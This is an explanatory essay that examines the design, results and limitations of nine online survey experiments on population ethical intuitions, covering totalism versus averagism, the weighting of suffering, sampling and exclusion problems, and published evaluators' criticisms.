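# What surveys can show about population ethics: limits and criticisms of Geoffrey Goodwin's experiments

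## The experiments and the moral questions behind them

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its questions include whether ten billion contented people would be better than one billion very happy ones, and whether it is good in itself that a new happy person comes into existence. Philosophers have argued over such cases since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), often by appeal to their own intuitions. In *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), Geoffrey Goodwin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and three co-authors report nine online experiments in which members of the American public judged imaginary populations that differed in size and happiness.

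The dispute is about how much anyone can conclude from the answers. Critics doubt that an average rating describes anyone's actual view, that the questions measured what they were meant to measure, and that survey answers can bear on which moral theory is right. The researchers call their work purely descriptive and warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from the results. They also suggest that many people, after careful thought, might support one particular family of theories.

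According to the paper's credit statement, Lucius Caviola, then at Harvard, conceived the project and wrote the first draft. He and David Althaus, of the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, collected and analysed the data. All four authors, including Goodwin and the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, helped to plan the studies, interpret the results and write the manuscript. The research was funded by the Center on Long-Term Risk and Effective Altruism Funds, a grant-maker in a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Whether creating happy people has value matters to such funders. According to the paper, someone who thinks it does has a reason to make preventing human extinction a high priority, while someone who thinks it doesn't may prefer to help people alive now or to reduce future suffering.

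### The competing views

A population axiology is a theory of which populations are better than others when they differ in size and welfare. Greaves's survey of the field, *Population axiology*, starts with the two simplest. Totalism holds that the better population is the one with more total welfare, which is the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. Averagism holds that the better population is the one with higher average welfare, whatever its size.

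The two diverge when someone joins a population at a level below the average. Most of the experiments used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, through 0, a neutral state, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable. One example compares 1,000 people at +100 with 2,000 people, half at +100 and half at +10. The table shows the calculations for this pair and its mirror image in suffering.

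| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at +100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 people at +100 and 1,000 at +10 | 110,000 | 55 |
| 1,000 people at −100 | −100,000 | −100 |
| 1,000 people at −100 and 1,000 at −10 | −110,000 | −55 |

Totalism favours the larger happy population and the smaller miserable one. Averagism reverses both verdicts.

Each theory has a consequence that most people find hard to accept. Under totalism, 100,001 people at +1 are better than 1,000 people at +100. This illustrates the Repugnant Conclusion. In Parfit's own version, quoted in *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg, 2019), some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better than a population of at least ten billion people whose quality of life is very high. Averagism avoids this but implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding unhappy people can be better than adding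 happy people. If there are already 1,000 people at +100, adding 1,000 people at +10 lowers the average to 55, whereas adding ten people at −100 lowers it only to about 98, so under averagism it is better to add the ten who suffer.

Other philosophers reject totalism's assumption that adding a happy life makes the world better. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The intuition of neutrality is the view that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse. The procreation asymmetry combines this intuition with the view that adding an unhappy person is bad. The asymmetry is easy to confuse with giving suffering extra weight, which means requiring more than one unit of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering. But someone who gives suffering extra weight may still think it good to create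 a happy person, which the asymmetry rules out.

Philosophers have proved several impossibility theorems in population ethics. These show that, for several lists of attractive principles, no axiology can satisfy every principle on the list. Greaves concludes that choosing an axiology appears to come down to which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. That is some reason to find out which intuitions people have and how firmly they hold them.

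### Weighing happiness against suffering

The researchers recruited participants through MTurk and, for one study, Prolific, which are online platforms where researchers pay people to answer surveys. The abstract gives 5,776 participants, but the recruitment figures for the nine studies add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions. The researchers asked how good a population is, or which of two would be better or preferable, but not what anyone ought to do.

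In Study 1a, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some permanently in a state like falling in love and the rest in a state like torture. They then stated what percentage would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its nonexistence. The mean answer was 75.6%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Another group answered the same question about the share of happy time within each life, and their mean answer was 75.0%.

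Torture may be more intense than falling in love, in which case we could learn little from these numbers about the moral weight of suffering. In Study 1c, Caviola and colleagues therefore made both states mild and stipulated that they were equally intense, so that anyone in this world would find an hour of one followed by an hour of the other exactly neutral overall. Participants who accepted the stipulation still asked for 61.8% happy people on average, and for 60.4% happy time. The researchers infer that the imbalance comes at least partly from how people value suffering, and not only from how intense they imagine it to be.

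Study 1b varied the intensities of happiness and suffering, and its results make the percentages harder to interpret as a fixed weight. On average, participants required 82% of people to be happy when mild happiness was set against extreme suffering, and 62% when extreme happiness was set against mild suffering. Suppose that "mild" meant 1 and "extreme" meant 100, as the labels on the scale suggest. Someone who simply added up welfare would then require more than 99% happy people in the first case and only about 1% in the second. The participants' answers differed in the same direction, but by only twenty points. In the first case, they required a smaller share of happy people than simple addition would.

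### Adding one person

Studies 2a and 2b dealt with people who would not otherwise exist. Participants in Study 2a imagined a world of one million people at level 0 and rated how much better or worse it would be with one more person in it. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with 4 for "equally good". The average rating was 5.06 when the added person was at +100 and 3.08 when the person was at −100. Even when the person was at 0, the average was slightly above the midpoint, at 4.23.

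The intuition of neutrality and the procreation asymmetry both predict a rating of 4 for the happy newcomer, so the mean fits neither. The amount by which the happy newcomer raised the rating also did not differ significantly from the amount by which the unhappy one lowered it. Study 2b found the same pattern with separate groups for the two cases. In a previously empty world, the happy newcomer scored 5.64 and the unhappy one 2.38. In a world that already held ten billion neutral people, the scores were 4.74 and 3.14. The authors think the stronger reactions to the empty world may reflect a concern with averages, since one newcomer sets the average in an empty world but barely shifts it among ten billion people.

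Earlier work by the economist Dean Spears supports the same conclusion about the procreation asymmetry. Spears asked people about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Caviola and colleagues report that nearly 75% of respondents thought the prospects of a happy life and of a miserable one both mattered morally to the decision, while only 15% thought that just the prospect of misery did. But Spears asked only whether each prospect mattered, not how much, so respondents could still hold a milder asymmetry in which misery counts for more.

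### Totals, averages and the miserable world

The remaining four experiments tested totalism against averagism in stages. Study 3a held average happiness fixed and varied the size of the population, for example comparing 1,000 people with 10,000 who were equally happy. A strict averagist would be indifferent. Overall, participants preferred more happy people and fewer unhappy ones, although the preference for more happy people faded as the populations grew and reversed in the billions. Study 3b held total happiness fixed. Participants clearly preferred 4,000 people at +60 to 6,000 at +40, although both add up to 240,000. When the values were negative, they preferred the same total suffering to be spread over more people, so that each suffered less.

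People seem to care about both total and average welfare, and Study 3c tested how they trade one for the other. Participants tended to prefer 100,000 people at +90 to 1,000 people at +100, and were roughly indifferent when the larger population was at +70. When it was at +50, they preferred the smaller population, even if the larger one had a billion people and 500,000 times the total welfare. Goodwin and his colleagues suspect that there is a threshold of average welfare below which no increase in numbers can compensate.

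The paper's most striking result came from Study 3d, which used the populations in the table above, along with versions in which the additional thousand people were at ±50 or ±90. The instructions added that the two groups lived too far apart ever to meet, so that inequality between them should not count. In the happy version, participants tended to prefer the original 1,000 people at +100 alone to a population that also included a thousand people at +10, although the additional people had lives worth living and took nothing from anyone. In the unhappy version, they tended to prefer the larger population, in which 1,000 people at −100 were joined by another thousand who were suffering less badly, even when the additional people were at −90. Adding people at −90 raises the average from −100 to −95 but nearly doubles the total suffering, from −100,000 to −190,000.

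Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the averagist choice) to 7 (the totalist choice), with 4 meaning indifference. Among those told to rely on intuition, the mean for the unhappy version rose from 2.27 when the additional people were at −10 to 3.30 when they were at −90. Among those told to reflect, the means were somewhat closer to the midpoint but still on the averagist side, so at −90 participants leaned only mildly toward the averagist choice.

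Caviola and colleagues describe this pattern as "akin to" the Sadistic Conclusion. The qualification matters because the Sadistic Conclusion is about a choice between adding unhappy people and adding happy people, whereas participants in Study 3d compared a miserable world with a larger miserable world. They were asked which of two civilisations would be better if only one could exist, and the question did not mention adding anyone. When the researchers afterwards asked in general terms about new people whose lives would not be worth living but who would be less unhappy than the existing average, participants said on average that it would be bad if these people came into existence.

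### Why suffering weighs more in one set of studies than in the other

Participants gave suffering extra weight in Studies 1a to 1c but not in Studies 2a and 2b. Goodwin and his coauthors had predicted the extra weight in both sets of studies, and much of the later criticism starts from its absence in the second.

A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. In Study 1b, participants required on average that 72% of people be extremely happy to offset the extreme suffering of the rest, or about two and a half happy people for each unhappy one. In Study 2a, a newcomer at +100 raised the rating by 1.06 points. If the same ratio applied, a newcomer at −100 should have lowered it by about 2.7 points, to 1.3, but the mean was 3.08. Ratings on a seven-point scale need not be proportional to value, but one would expect them to show some of the imbalance, and they showed none.

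The authors' explanation is that people judge a whole state differently from a change. Participants in Study 1a decide what balance of happiness and suffering would make a whole world's existence acceptable, while those in Study 2a consider only the difference that one more person makes. Someone can think that adding a happy person is as good as adding a miserable person is bad, and also that it would be better if a world with nearly as many miserable people as happy ones did not exist.

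These two thoughts are consistent only if the value of a world is not the sum of what each new person adds. Suppose we build a population from nothing by adding happy and equally unhappy people in pairs. If the two members of each pair always cancel out, the finished world is neutral at 50% happy people, not at 61% or 75%. Someone who keeps both answers must therefore hold that the value of adding a person depends on who is already there. Studies 2a and 2b do not rule this out, because the newcomer always joined either nobody or a neutral population, and Goodwin and his co-authors acknowledge that they cannot say how people would judge newcomers closer to the existing average. The empty world in Study 2b is still awkward for this explanation. Adding one person to an empty world produces a world of one person, so judging the change is very close to judging the resulting world, yet the ratings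 were still symmetrical.

None of the nine experiments tests the explanation, and the authors leave that to future research. David Reinstein, who summarised two evaluations of the paper for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public assessments of research, searched for follow-up work and found none. One of the evaluators, Stijn Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, also finds the two sets of results apparently contradictory. He thinks the authors missed a possible reason, which is that participants in Studies 1a to 1c were asked what would make a world positive overall, but never what would make it negative.

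## Who answered, and what the averages hide

All participants in the nine studies were Americans who did small paid tasks online. Caviola and colleagues recruited for eight of the studies on MTurk through Positly, a service that blocks duplicate and suspicious internet addresses. Positly also accepts only workers who have completed at least 500 tasks, have an approval rate above 96% and consistently pass attention checks. For Study 2b, the researchers used Prolific and required 100 earlier submissions and a 98% approval rate.

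| Study | Fee per person | Recruited | Analysed | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | $0.35 | 529 | 474 | 10% |
| 1b | $0.35 | 431 | 356 | 17% |
| 1c | $0.35 | 283 | 278 | 2% |
| 2a | $0.40 | 162 | 157 | 3% |
| 2b (Prolific) | $0.40 | 402 | 369 | 8% |
| 3a | $0.45 | 868 | 789 | 9% |
| 3b | $0.45 | 866 | 825 | 5% |
| 3c | $0.45 | 622 | 461 | 26% |
| 3d | $0.40 | 613 | 482 | 21% |
| All | | 4,776 | 4,191 | 12% |

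The studies recruited 4,776 participants in total, exactly a thousand fewer than the 5,776 in the abstract. In the April 2021 preprint, which has only one Study 2, Caviola and colleagues give 4,374 participants, the number in the eight MTurk studies. Study 2b accounts for the other 402. The most likely explanation for the abstract's figure is a mistyped digit. The paper has other small slips, such as a median in Study 3a that is 1.5 million in the results but 1 million in the discussion. The wrong total remains in Caviola and colleagues' 2024 working-paper listing, but it affects no result, because each analysis uses only its own study's participants.

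### What an online sample can represent

People choose to join these platforms and choose which tasks to do, so none of the nine groups is a random sample of Americans. This matters less for comparisons between randomly assigned groups, such as the finding in Study 3d that participants told to reflect were less averagist than those told to follow their intuition. It matters more for individual figures, such as the 75% in Study 1a. That figure comes from 474 MTurk workers, and the study's design doesn't show that it holds for the country as a whole.

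The demographic differences that Caviola and colleagues report are too small to change that figure much. In Study 1a, women required 78.4% happy people or happy time and men 72.4%. Women made up 49% of the sample, so raising their share to 51% would move the average by less than a fifth of a point. Liberals also asked for more happiness than conservatives, with a correlation of −0.17. Even if the sample were a full standard deviation more liberal than the country, a very large bias, correcting for it would lower the average by only about three points, leaving it above 70%. Unmeasured traits are harder to dismiss. For example, someone who has completed 500 online tasks may be unusually willing to accept odd stipulations and move on.

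The fees also give some reason to worry about how much effort participants made. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 35 cents pays for about three minutes. In Studies 3c and 3d, the researchers asked half the participants to "think long and hard" but paid them the same flat fee as the others.

Answers from MTurk can also be unstable. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an older forum post, describes two MTurk samples of more than 200 people who answered an identically worded question about the chance of human extinction. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other. Very small probabilities are an extreme case, since respondents can easily add zeros, but the population ethics studies look steadier. Study 1b repeated Study 1a's question about extreme happiness and extreme suffering with new participants and an added numerical scale, and the average was 72%, compared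 with 76% in Study 1a. The symmetrical ratings for happy and unhappy newcomers appeared on both MTurk and Prolific.

AI-written answers are very unlikely to explain any of this, because Goodwin and his coauthors submitted the paper in April 2021 and revised it that October, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Anyone repeating the experiments now would find such answers harder to rule out. A chatbot can easily say what level 0 on a happiness scale means or how many people live in Civilisation A, so it would pass the checks that removed many human participants. Its training text also includes the philosophical debate, so it might give a philosopher's answer to a question meant for laypeople.

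### The people who failed the checks

Study 3c lost a larger share of its participants than any of the other studies. Of the 161 people excluded, 159 gave a wrong answer when the researchers asked how someone at level 0 would feel. The right answer was "neither good nor bad", but 96 people said extremely unhappy, 46 extremely happy and 17 mildly happy. Random clicking would probably have spread the errors more evenly. My guess is that people misread the scale, which the errors fit but don't prove. Many may have taken 0 for the bottom, as on an ordinary rating from 0 to 100.

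Someone who reads the scale that way would consider a world at +50 mediocre, so their preference for a thousand people at +100 is little evidence of how they weigh average against total happiness.

The exclusions in Study 3d raise a different problem. The researchers told participants that a life above 0 is worth living and a life below 0 is not, and excluded anyone who did not accept this. Of the 131 people excluded, 67 rejected the claim about lives below 0, 16 rejected the claim about lives above 0, and 68 failed an attention check, with some failing on more than one count.

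The Unjournal's anonymous second evaluator objects to this kind of filter. Bruers, Treich and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, describe this evaluator as roughly an experimental economist and moderately favourable to the paper. *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) praises the experiments as well designed. But in a passage that Reinstein quotes, the evaluator calls the acceptance requirement "a double-edged sword" because it makes the remaining answers easier to interpret but removes people who may have had a good reason to refuse. The evaluator also complains that Study 1b had no such requirement, so it is unclear whether its participants accepted the scale.

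Caviola and colleagues give a good reason to reject the premise of Study 3d. In their discussion of limitations, they suggest that people might think Van Gogh's life was worth living because of what he achieved, even if it held more suffering than happiness. A participant who applied that thought to lives at −10 would have rejected the premise, and the researchers would have dropped that participant's answers.

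Goodwin and his coauthors had anticipated part of the objection. They repeated the analyses for Studies 3c and 3d with everyone included and found the same pattern, so the main results do not depend on who was removed. But we still cannot tell what the objectors would have preferred to say, because someone who rejects the premise still has to pick a number from 1 to 7. Only Study 2b let participants answer that the question made no sense to them or that they did not know. Seven people gave one of these answers, about 2% of those who had passed the other checks.

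### One average, several views

The same evaluator calls the paper's claim that "people believe" in a certain trade-off between happiness and suffering "a statistical fallacy". The evaluator argues that an average of different moral positions need not be the view of any actual person.

In Study 1c, where the happiness and suffering were equally intense, the average answer was about 61% happiness, or roughly one and a half units of happiness for each unit of suffering. But the most common answer was 51%, which is what someone who weighs the two equally would say when asked for a positive balance. Altogether, 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, so the remaining 63% must have averaged about 67%, or two units of happiness for each unit of suffering. The overall average therefore combines a large group who gave suffering no extra weight with a majority who, on average, gave it considerably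 more weight than the 61% figure suggests.

Caviola and colleagues themselves plot the individual answers, give the 37% figure and say that a substantial proportion of participants weighed happiness and suffering equally. The charge of fallacy is therefore too strong for Study 1c, where the average correctly describes the group. It applies better to the paper's general discussion, which presents "the average person's intuitions" as a mixture of two theories, one that weighs happiness and suffering equally and one that counts only suffering. A mixed group can produce that average even if few of its members hold a mixed view.

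When participants in Study 3c compared 1,000 people at +100 with 100,000 people at +70, their answers pointed to disagreement more than to the rough indifference suggested by the averages. The average ratings were 3.51 under intuition and 4.21 under reflection, close to the midpoint of 4. But the standard deviations, which measure how far answers spread around the average, were 2.08 and 2.17. Answers spread evenly over all seven options would have a standard deviation of exactly 2. The group average can therefore cross 4 at a point where no individual would accept the trade.

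In Study 3d, Caviola and colleagues use individual answers to argue that most people combine averagism and totalism. When the additional people were at ±10, 40% of participants chose the extreme averagist answer and 7% the extreme totalist one. At ±90, the shares were 17% and 16%. Most of the others chose something in between, which fits a mixed view. But an answer of 3 or 5 could also come from someone who accepts one principle and feels unsure about the case.

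Averages can also make a group look inconsistent when its members are not. On average, participants gave extra weight to suffering in one of two sets of studies (1a to 1c and 2a to 2b) and treated happiness and suffering symmetrically in the other. Because the researchers recruited separately for each set, this difference does not show that any one person gave conflicting answers. Study 3d offers better evidence of conflict within individuals. In that study, 27% of participants in the happy condition and 35% in the unhappy condition gave an averagist answer to the concrete comparisons and a totalist answer to the general question about adding people.

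Reinstein asks for medians, plots of the distributions and confidence intervals, and thinks these would be easy to produce. Goodwin and his coauthors have put their data and analysis code online, so other researchers could produce them without running a new survey.

### How much the missing asymmetry shows

The evaluator also doubts results where the researchers found no difference, because a small study can easily miss a real one. Study 2a had 157 participants after exclusions. The researchers chose its size by rough approximation, without formally calculating statistical power, and did not register their plans in advance.

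The happy newcomer moved the average rating 1.06 points from the midpoint and the unhappy one moved it 0.92, a difference of 0.14 with a t-value of 1.23. Dividing the difference by the t-value gives a standard error of about 0.11, and so a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.37. The data are therefore consistent with perfect symmetry, with a reaction to the happy newcomer that is about a third of a point stronger, or with a slightly stronger reaction to the unhappy one. The interval suggests that the predicted extra weight on suffering is small, if it exists.

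But that conclusion depends on measuring from the midpoint. In Study 2a, the average rating for a neutral newcomer was 4.23, which suggests that participants mildly favored adding new people as such. Relative to that average, a happy newcomer raised the rating by 0.83 points and an unhappy one lowered it by 1.15, or 1.4 times as much. The published averages from Study 2b give ratios of about 1.3 in both the empty and the full world. These ratios are not far below the 1.5 in Study 1c.

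Caviola and colleagues controlled for the rating of the neutral newcomer and still found symmetry. But their method appears to compare the two reactions among people with an average liking for newcomers, when the relevant comparison is among people with none. Adding the control barely changes the test statistic for Study 2a, as one would expect if the comparison still included that liking. The margin of error for the recalculated ratios depends on how each person's answers varied together, which cannot be worked out from the published averages. The ratios therefore justify reanalysing the data but are not yet a finding. If reanalysis confirms them, someone could consistently think that a new life has a little value of its own and that suffering weighs more than happiness. Much of the apparent conflict between the two sets of studies would then disappear.

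The evidence against strict neutrality about happy people is firmer. The 95% interval around the happy newcomer's average is about 4.9 to 5.2, well above the 4 that the intuition of neutrality predicts. A sizeable minority may still hold that view. If a third of participants had answered 4, the others would have needed to average only 5.6 to produce the same result.

### Evidence from outside the United States

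The anonymous evaluator gives an 80% to 100% probability that participants really thought adding a person with a neutral life improved the world, but wants researchers to repeat Study 2a around the world and suggests testing whether the answer varies with each country's living conditions. People in rich and poor countries might well have different ideas of what a neutral life is and whether the world has room for another person.

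Goodwin's later work includes a study of participants from China, but on another subject. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (2024), a working paper by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues including Goodwin and Joshua Lewis, reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants saw preventing human extinction as a priority that deserves far more resources, but as only one of several important issues. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Arguments did little to change how important participants thought the issue was.

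The University of Cambridge's repository lists *Beliefs about the end of humanity* as an accepted, peer-reviewed version without a journal name, and Caviola's own list of publications doesn't give one either. A revised preprint is titled *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*.

These studies extend the research to a second country but don't replicate the population comparisons. Someone can want to prevent extinction because it would kill everyone now alive, or because it would end human culture, and have no view on whether a larger happy population is better than a smaller one. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by the same four researchers, comes closer to the original questions. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a humanity that lasts longer with fewer people alive at a time, for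 example one million people for 300,000 years. The researchers propose that people value humanity's continued existence in addition to the welfare of its members. This might explain why the median participant in Study 3a gave 100 as the ideal size for a civilisation of unhappy people, although a concern for welfare alone would favour zero.

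## Question wording, the happiness scale and very large numbers

Participants in Studies 1a to 1c said what would make a world positive overall, but not what would make it negative. In comments that Reinstein quotes, Bruers argues that their answers are therefore compatible with weighing happiness and suffering equally.

Someone might require 61% happy people (close to the average in Study 1c) before calling a world positive, either out of caution or because they give suffering more weight than happiness. A cautious person who weighs the two equally might also require 61% unhappy people before calling a world negative, and have no verdict on anything in between. Someone who gives suffering about one and a half times the weight of happiness would call a world negative as soon as more than 39% of its people were unhappy.

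Asking both questions would tell these two people apart. Let *p* be the percentage of happy people required for a positive verdict and *q* the percentage of unhappy people required for a negative one. The undecided band is then *p* + *q* − 100 points wide and centred on 50 + (*p* − *q*)/2 per cent happy people. A centre of 50 means that the person weighs happiness and suffering equally, however wide the band is, while a centre above 50 means that they give suffering extra weight. Answers of *p* = 61 and *q* = 50 would show both some indecision and some extra weight on suffering, since the band would be eleven points wide and centred on 55.5.

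The existing data are inconclusive. The most common answer in Study 1c was 51%, which implies no band, but most participants gave a higher figure. In Study 1b, the average rose from 65% when happiness and suffering were both mild to 72% when both were extreme. The researchers had predicted this because they thought suffering gets worse faster than happiness gets better. The rise could equally reflect a greater reluctance to approve of any world that contains torture. It also narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

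### Torture, love and a button

Intensity is another possible explanation. Someone who thinks torture is more intense than falling in love could need three happy people to outweigh each tortured one without giving suffering extra weight. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that the numerical scale in Study 1b did not remove this problem, because participants could still picture −100 as further from neutral than +100.

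In Study 1c, only four people refused to assume that the happiness and suffering were equally intense. Afterwards, 83% said they had kept to this assumption while answering, 9% said they had imagined the happiness as more intense, and 8% the suffering. The results were the same among those who said they had kept to it.

So intensity cannot be the whole explanation where the experiences are mild. But the share of participants who answered 50% or 51% rose from 20% in Study 1b, where both states were mild, to 37% in Study 1c, which added the stipulation. Intensity therefore probably accounts for some of the three-to-one ratio in Study 1a, though nobody has run the same check on torture and bliss. The check doesn't answer Bruers's objection, since Study 1c used the same one-sided question.

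Answers changed much more when the question involved an action. In a pilot study, participants imagined a button that would create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant would push it only if it created at least 1,000 happy people. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports 172 participants and a ratio of roughly 100 to 1. At that ratio, 99% of people are happy, compared with 75% in Study 1a, even though "generally suffer" is much milder than torture.

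The question changed in substance as well as wording, so this is not a pure framing effect. Someone can think a world would be good on balance and still think it wrong to create it, knowing that ten people in it will suffer. Caviola and colleagues distinguish judging outcomes from judging acts in this way, and add that framing might explain part of the gap. The form of the answer may be one such framing influence. A rise from 75% to 99% looks modest on a percentage scale, but with ten unhappy people it means going from 30 happy people to about 1,000. Researchers could separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of judging an act by keeping the open-ended number and dropping the button.

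An older pilot by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, with only 14 participants, also used a button. Pushing it would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused to push it, and no one named an amount below 800 minutes of pleasure as enough to change their mind. When the pleasure would instead go to many people, for a minute each, all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough.

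### What the happiness scale leaves out

The Unjournal's anonymous evaluator objects to the "hedonic arithmetic" behind the scale from −100 to +100. In the extracts Reinstein published, the evaluator thinks that a person at +100 would probably adapt downward and a person at −50 upward, so it is unclear what a choice between such people measures. Caviola and colleagues partly dealt with this by telling participants in Studies 1a and 1b that the happy people were consistently happy. It is less clear whether anyone can imagine a person who never adapts. The researchers also concede that their scale may be more like one for beauty or taste, on which people's estimates differ, than one for mass.

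This problem is worse for some experiments than others, and it is serious for Study 3b. The study's two happy populations, 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40, have the same total happiness only if a life at +60 is exactly one and a half times as good as a life at +40. If a participant thinks it is twice as good, then by that participant's reading the smaller population has the greater total, and a totalist would choose it just as an averagist would. If −60 is likewise twice as bad as −40, a totalist would also choose the larger of the two unhappy populations. Both preferences that Caviola and colleagues attribute to averagism could therefore come from totalists who read the scale differently.

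Uncertainty about the distances between happiness levels is much less of a problem for Study 3c. A totalist could prefer 1,000 people at +100 to a billion at +50 only by holding that a life at +100 is more than a million times as good as one at +50. In Study 3d the distances don't matter at all. The additional people are at +10, and any totalist who accepts that lives above zero are good must favour the population that includes them.

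The evaluator also complains, in the abstract on The Unjournal's record, that the framework ignores important parts of human flourishing. The researchers make the same point with their Van Gogh example. Participants who assumed the imagined people had friendships and achievements would have seen some value even in unhappy lives and asked for fewer happy ones. That would make the percentages in Studies 1a to 1c too low as a measure of how people weigh suffering. It might also explain why participants thought a neutral newcomer improved the world slightly. The researchers specified that the newcomer's life was neutral in happiness and suffering, so participants could still have assumed it was good in other ways.

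Coleman and colleagues found that participants preferred a longer-lasting humanity, which is direct evidence of a value that the happiness scale omits. The shorter future had one billion people at a time for 300 years. Both futures had the same total number of people and the same happiness, so totalism and averagism each rank them equally. The researchers planned a follow-up to test whether people get a sense of personal meaning from knowing that humanity will continue.

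A single scale also suggests that people can rank any two populations. Some philosophers deny this and hold that one population can be neither better nor worse than another, nor exactly as good. Caviola and colleagues take some reassurance from Study 2b, where under 2% of participants said that the question made no sense or that they did not know the answer. But they acknowledge that people who think two populations are incomparable may understand the question and have an answer that was not among the options.

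Choosing the midpoint, "equally good", is not the same as judging two populations incomparable. If they were exactly equal, making one person in either of them slightly happier would make that population better, whereas it might not if they were incomparable. Study 2b was also unlikely to reveal a belief in incomparability, because its participants judged the addition of one person. A choice between 1,000 people at +100 and 100,000 at +70 gives far more reason to doubt that there is a common measure.

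### A thousand people and ten billion

Scope insensitivity is a failure to respond adequately to the number of individuals affected. In one well-known survey, people were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. If participants treat ten billion people as just another big number, their answers are weak evidence of how they value populations of that size.

Study 3a shows the problem most clearly. Participants compared pairs of civilisations, one with ten times as many people as the other. Within each pair, everyone was equally happy or equally unhappy. Participants then compared civilisations of the same sizes whose inhabitants were neither happy nor unhappy. In the table, 1 means a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, 4 no preference and 7 a strong preference for the larger.

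| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

The ratings for happy civilisations fell below 4, showing a small but statistically significant preference for one billion happy people over ten billion. Insensitivity to large numbers alone would have brought the ratings down to 4 but no further, so something must have counted against the larger civilisation. Insensitivity alone also doesn't predict the ratings for unhappy civilisations, which moved away from 4.

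Worry about crowding may have influenced participants' answers. The researchers told participants that the civilisations had several Earth-like planets and no trouble with resources, the environment or overpopulation. They also excluded 38 people who said afterwards that they had not assumed this. Several participants still mentioned overcrowding in their comments.

The ratings of neutral civilisations support an explanation of this kind. They fell by 1.17 points from the smallest pair to the largest, nearly as much as the 1.41 points for happy civilisations, although the inhabitants' welfare gave no reason to prefer either size. People who favoured larger neutral civilisations also tended to favour larger happy ones (correlation 0.70). Most of the decline therefore seems to come from people's attitudes to size itself.

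Using the neutral civilisations as a baseline also changes the result for suffering. Caviola and colleagues report that participants became more sensitive to the number of unhappy people as the numbers grew, and the raw ratings fit this. But the gap between the unhappy and neutral ratings shrank from 1.61 to 1.42 to 1.16, and the gap between the happy and neutral ratings shrank from 0.47 to 0.35 to 0.23. Apart from a general dislike of large populations, then, reactions to both suffering and happiness weakened as the numbers rose, much as scope insensitivity would predict. This calculation is rough, because the neutral averages pool people from both conditions and the unhappy ratings had less room to fall. Suffering still moved the ratings more than happiness did at every size, and the researchers found the same overall imbalance when they controlled for the neutral ratings.

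The Center for Reducing Suffering thinks the results reflect a moral view, also explored by some philosophers, in which each additional happy life adds less value than the one before, while each additional miserable life remains just as bad. That view can't explain the reversal, because ten billion happy people are still better than one billion if every extra happy life adds some value. A participant who prefers one billion must think the extra people make things worse, perhaps because a civilisation has an ideal size. When asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, the median participant said 1.5 million people.

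This was probably not a considered view about how many people should exist. The instructions did not say whether there were other human populations, so participants may have been choosing the size of one society among several, as someone might prefer a town to a megacity. The researchers also asked which civilisation participants would "prefer", which could have led them to think about where they would like to live.

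In Study 3c, which asked participants which civilisation would be "better", the aversion to billions did not appear. Raising the larger population at +50 from a million to a billion barely changed the happy ratings, which were 2.87 and 2.91 among people told to rely on intuition and 3.49 and 3.55 among those told to reflect. A dislike of huge populations should have lowered them. Participants may have been insensitive to number, or they may have applied the threshold of average welfare that the researchers propose. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

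### Totals that participants could not calculate

Participants had difficulty with totals even when the numbers were small. After making their choices in Study 3b, they were shown the pair of civilisations with 4,000 and 6,000 people again. About 80% identified which civilisation had the higher average, but only 47% saw that the totals were equal. When asked to calculate the totals, 35% of participants in the happy condition and about 25% in the unhappy condition got them right. More than a third gave 60 and 40, which are the levels of single individuals, so they had not multiplied by the number of people.

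Goodwin and his co-authors reply that the pattern was the same among participants who answered every one of these questions correctly. That is good evidence that the preference in Study 3b does not come from bad arithmetic. But participants answered the questions after making their choices, so even those who got them all right may not have thought about totals until then. An average of +90 is easy to judge because the scale stops at 100. As the researchers point out, a total of nine million has no such reference point, which may push people towards averages whatever their moral views.

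The anonymous evaluator goes further and asks whether the answers are moral intuitions or "merely random behavior". Random answers would not have fallen steadily from one column of the table to the next. A stronger objection is that participants had no experience of choosing between populations and gave whatever answer seemed socially appropriate. The evaluator accepts that this would affect every condition and leave the differences between conditions intact. The objection therefore casts more doubt on a figure such as the 75% in Study 1a than on the fall from 5.12 to 3.71 in Study 3a.

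### Answers to other questions

Spears (2017), in *Making people happy or making happy people?*, used different wording and found that, on average, people were more likely to choose a population when it was larger. Some of the experiments offered a choice between smaller populations with higher incomes and larger ones with lower incomes. In another, participants ranked populations of "10 billion" and "many more" people. Of these participants, 46% thought it better to have more people living excellent lives, 35% thought it better to have more people living good lives, and 69% thought it better to have fewer people living bad lives. These results resemble the billions column in the table, but they may do so because of a shared flaw, since participants in this experiment also mentioned overpopulation in their comments.

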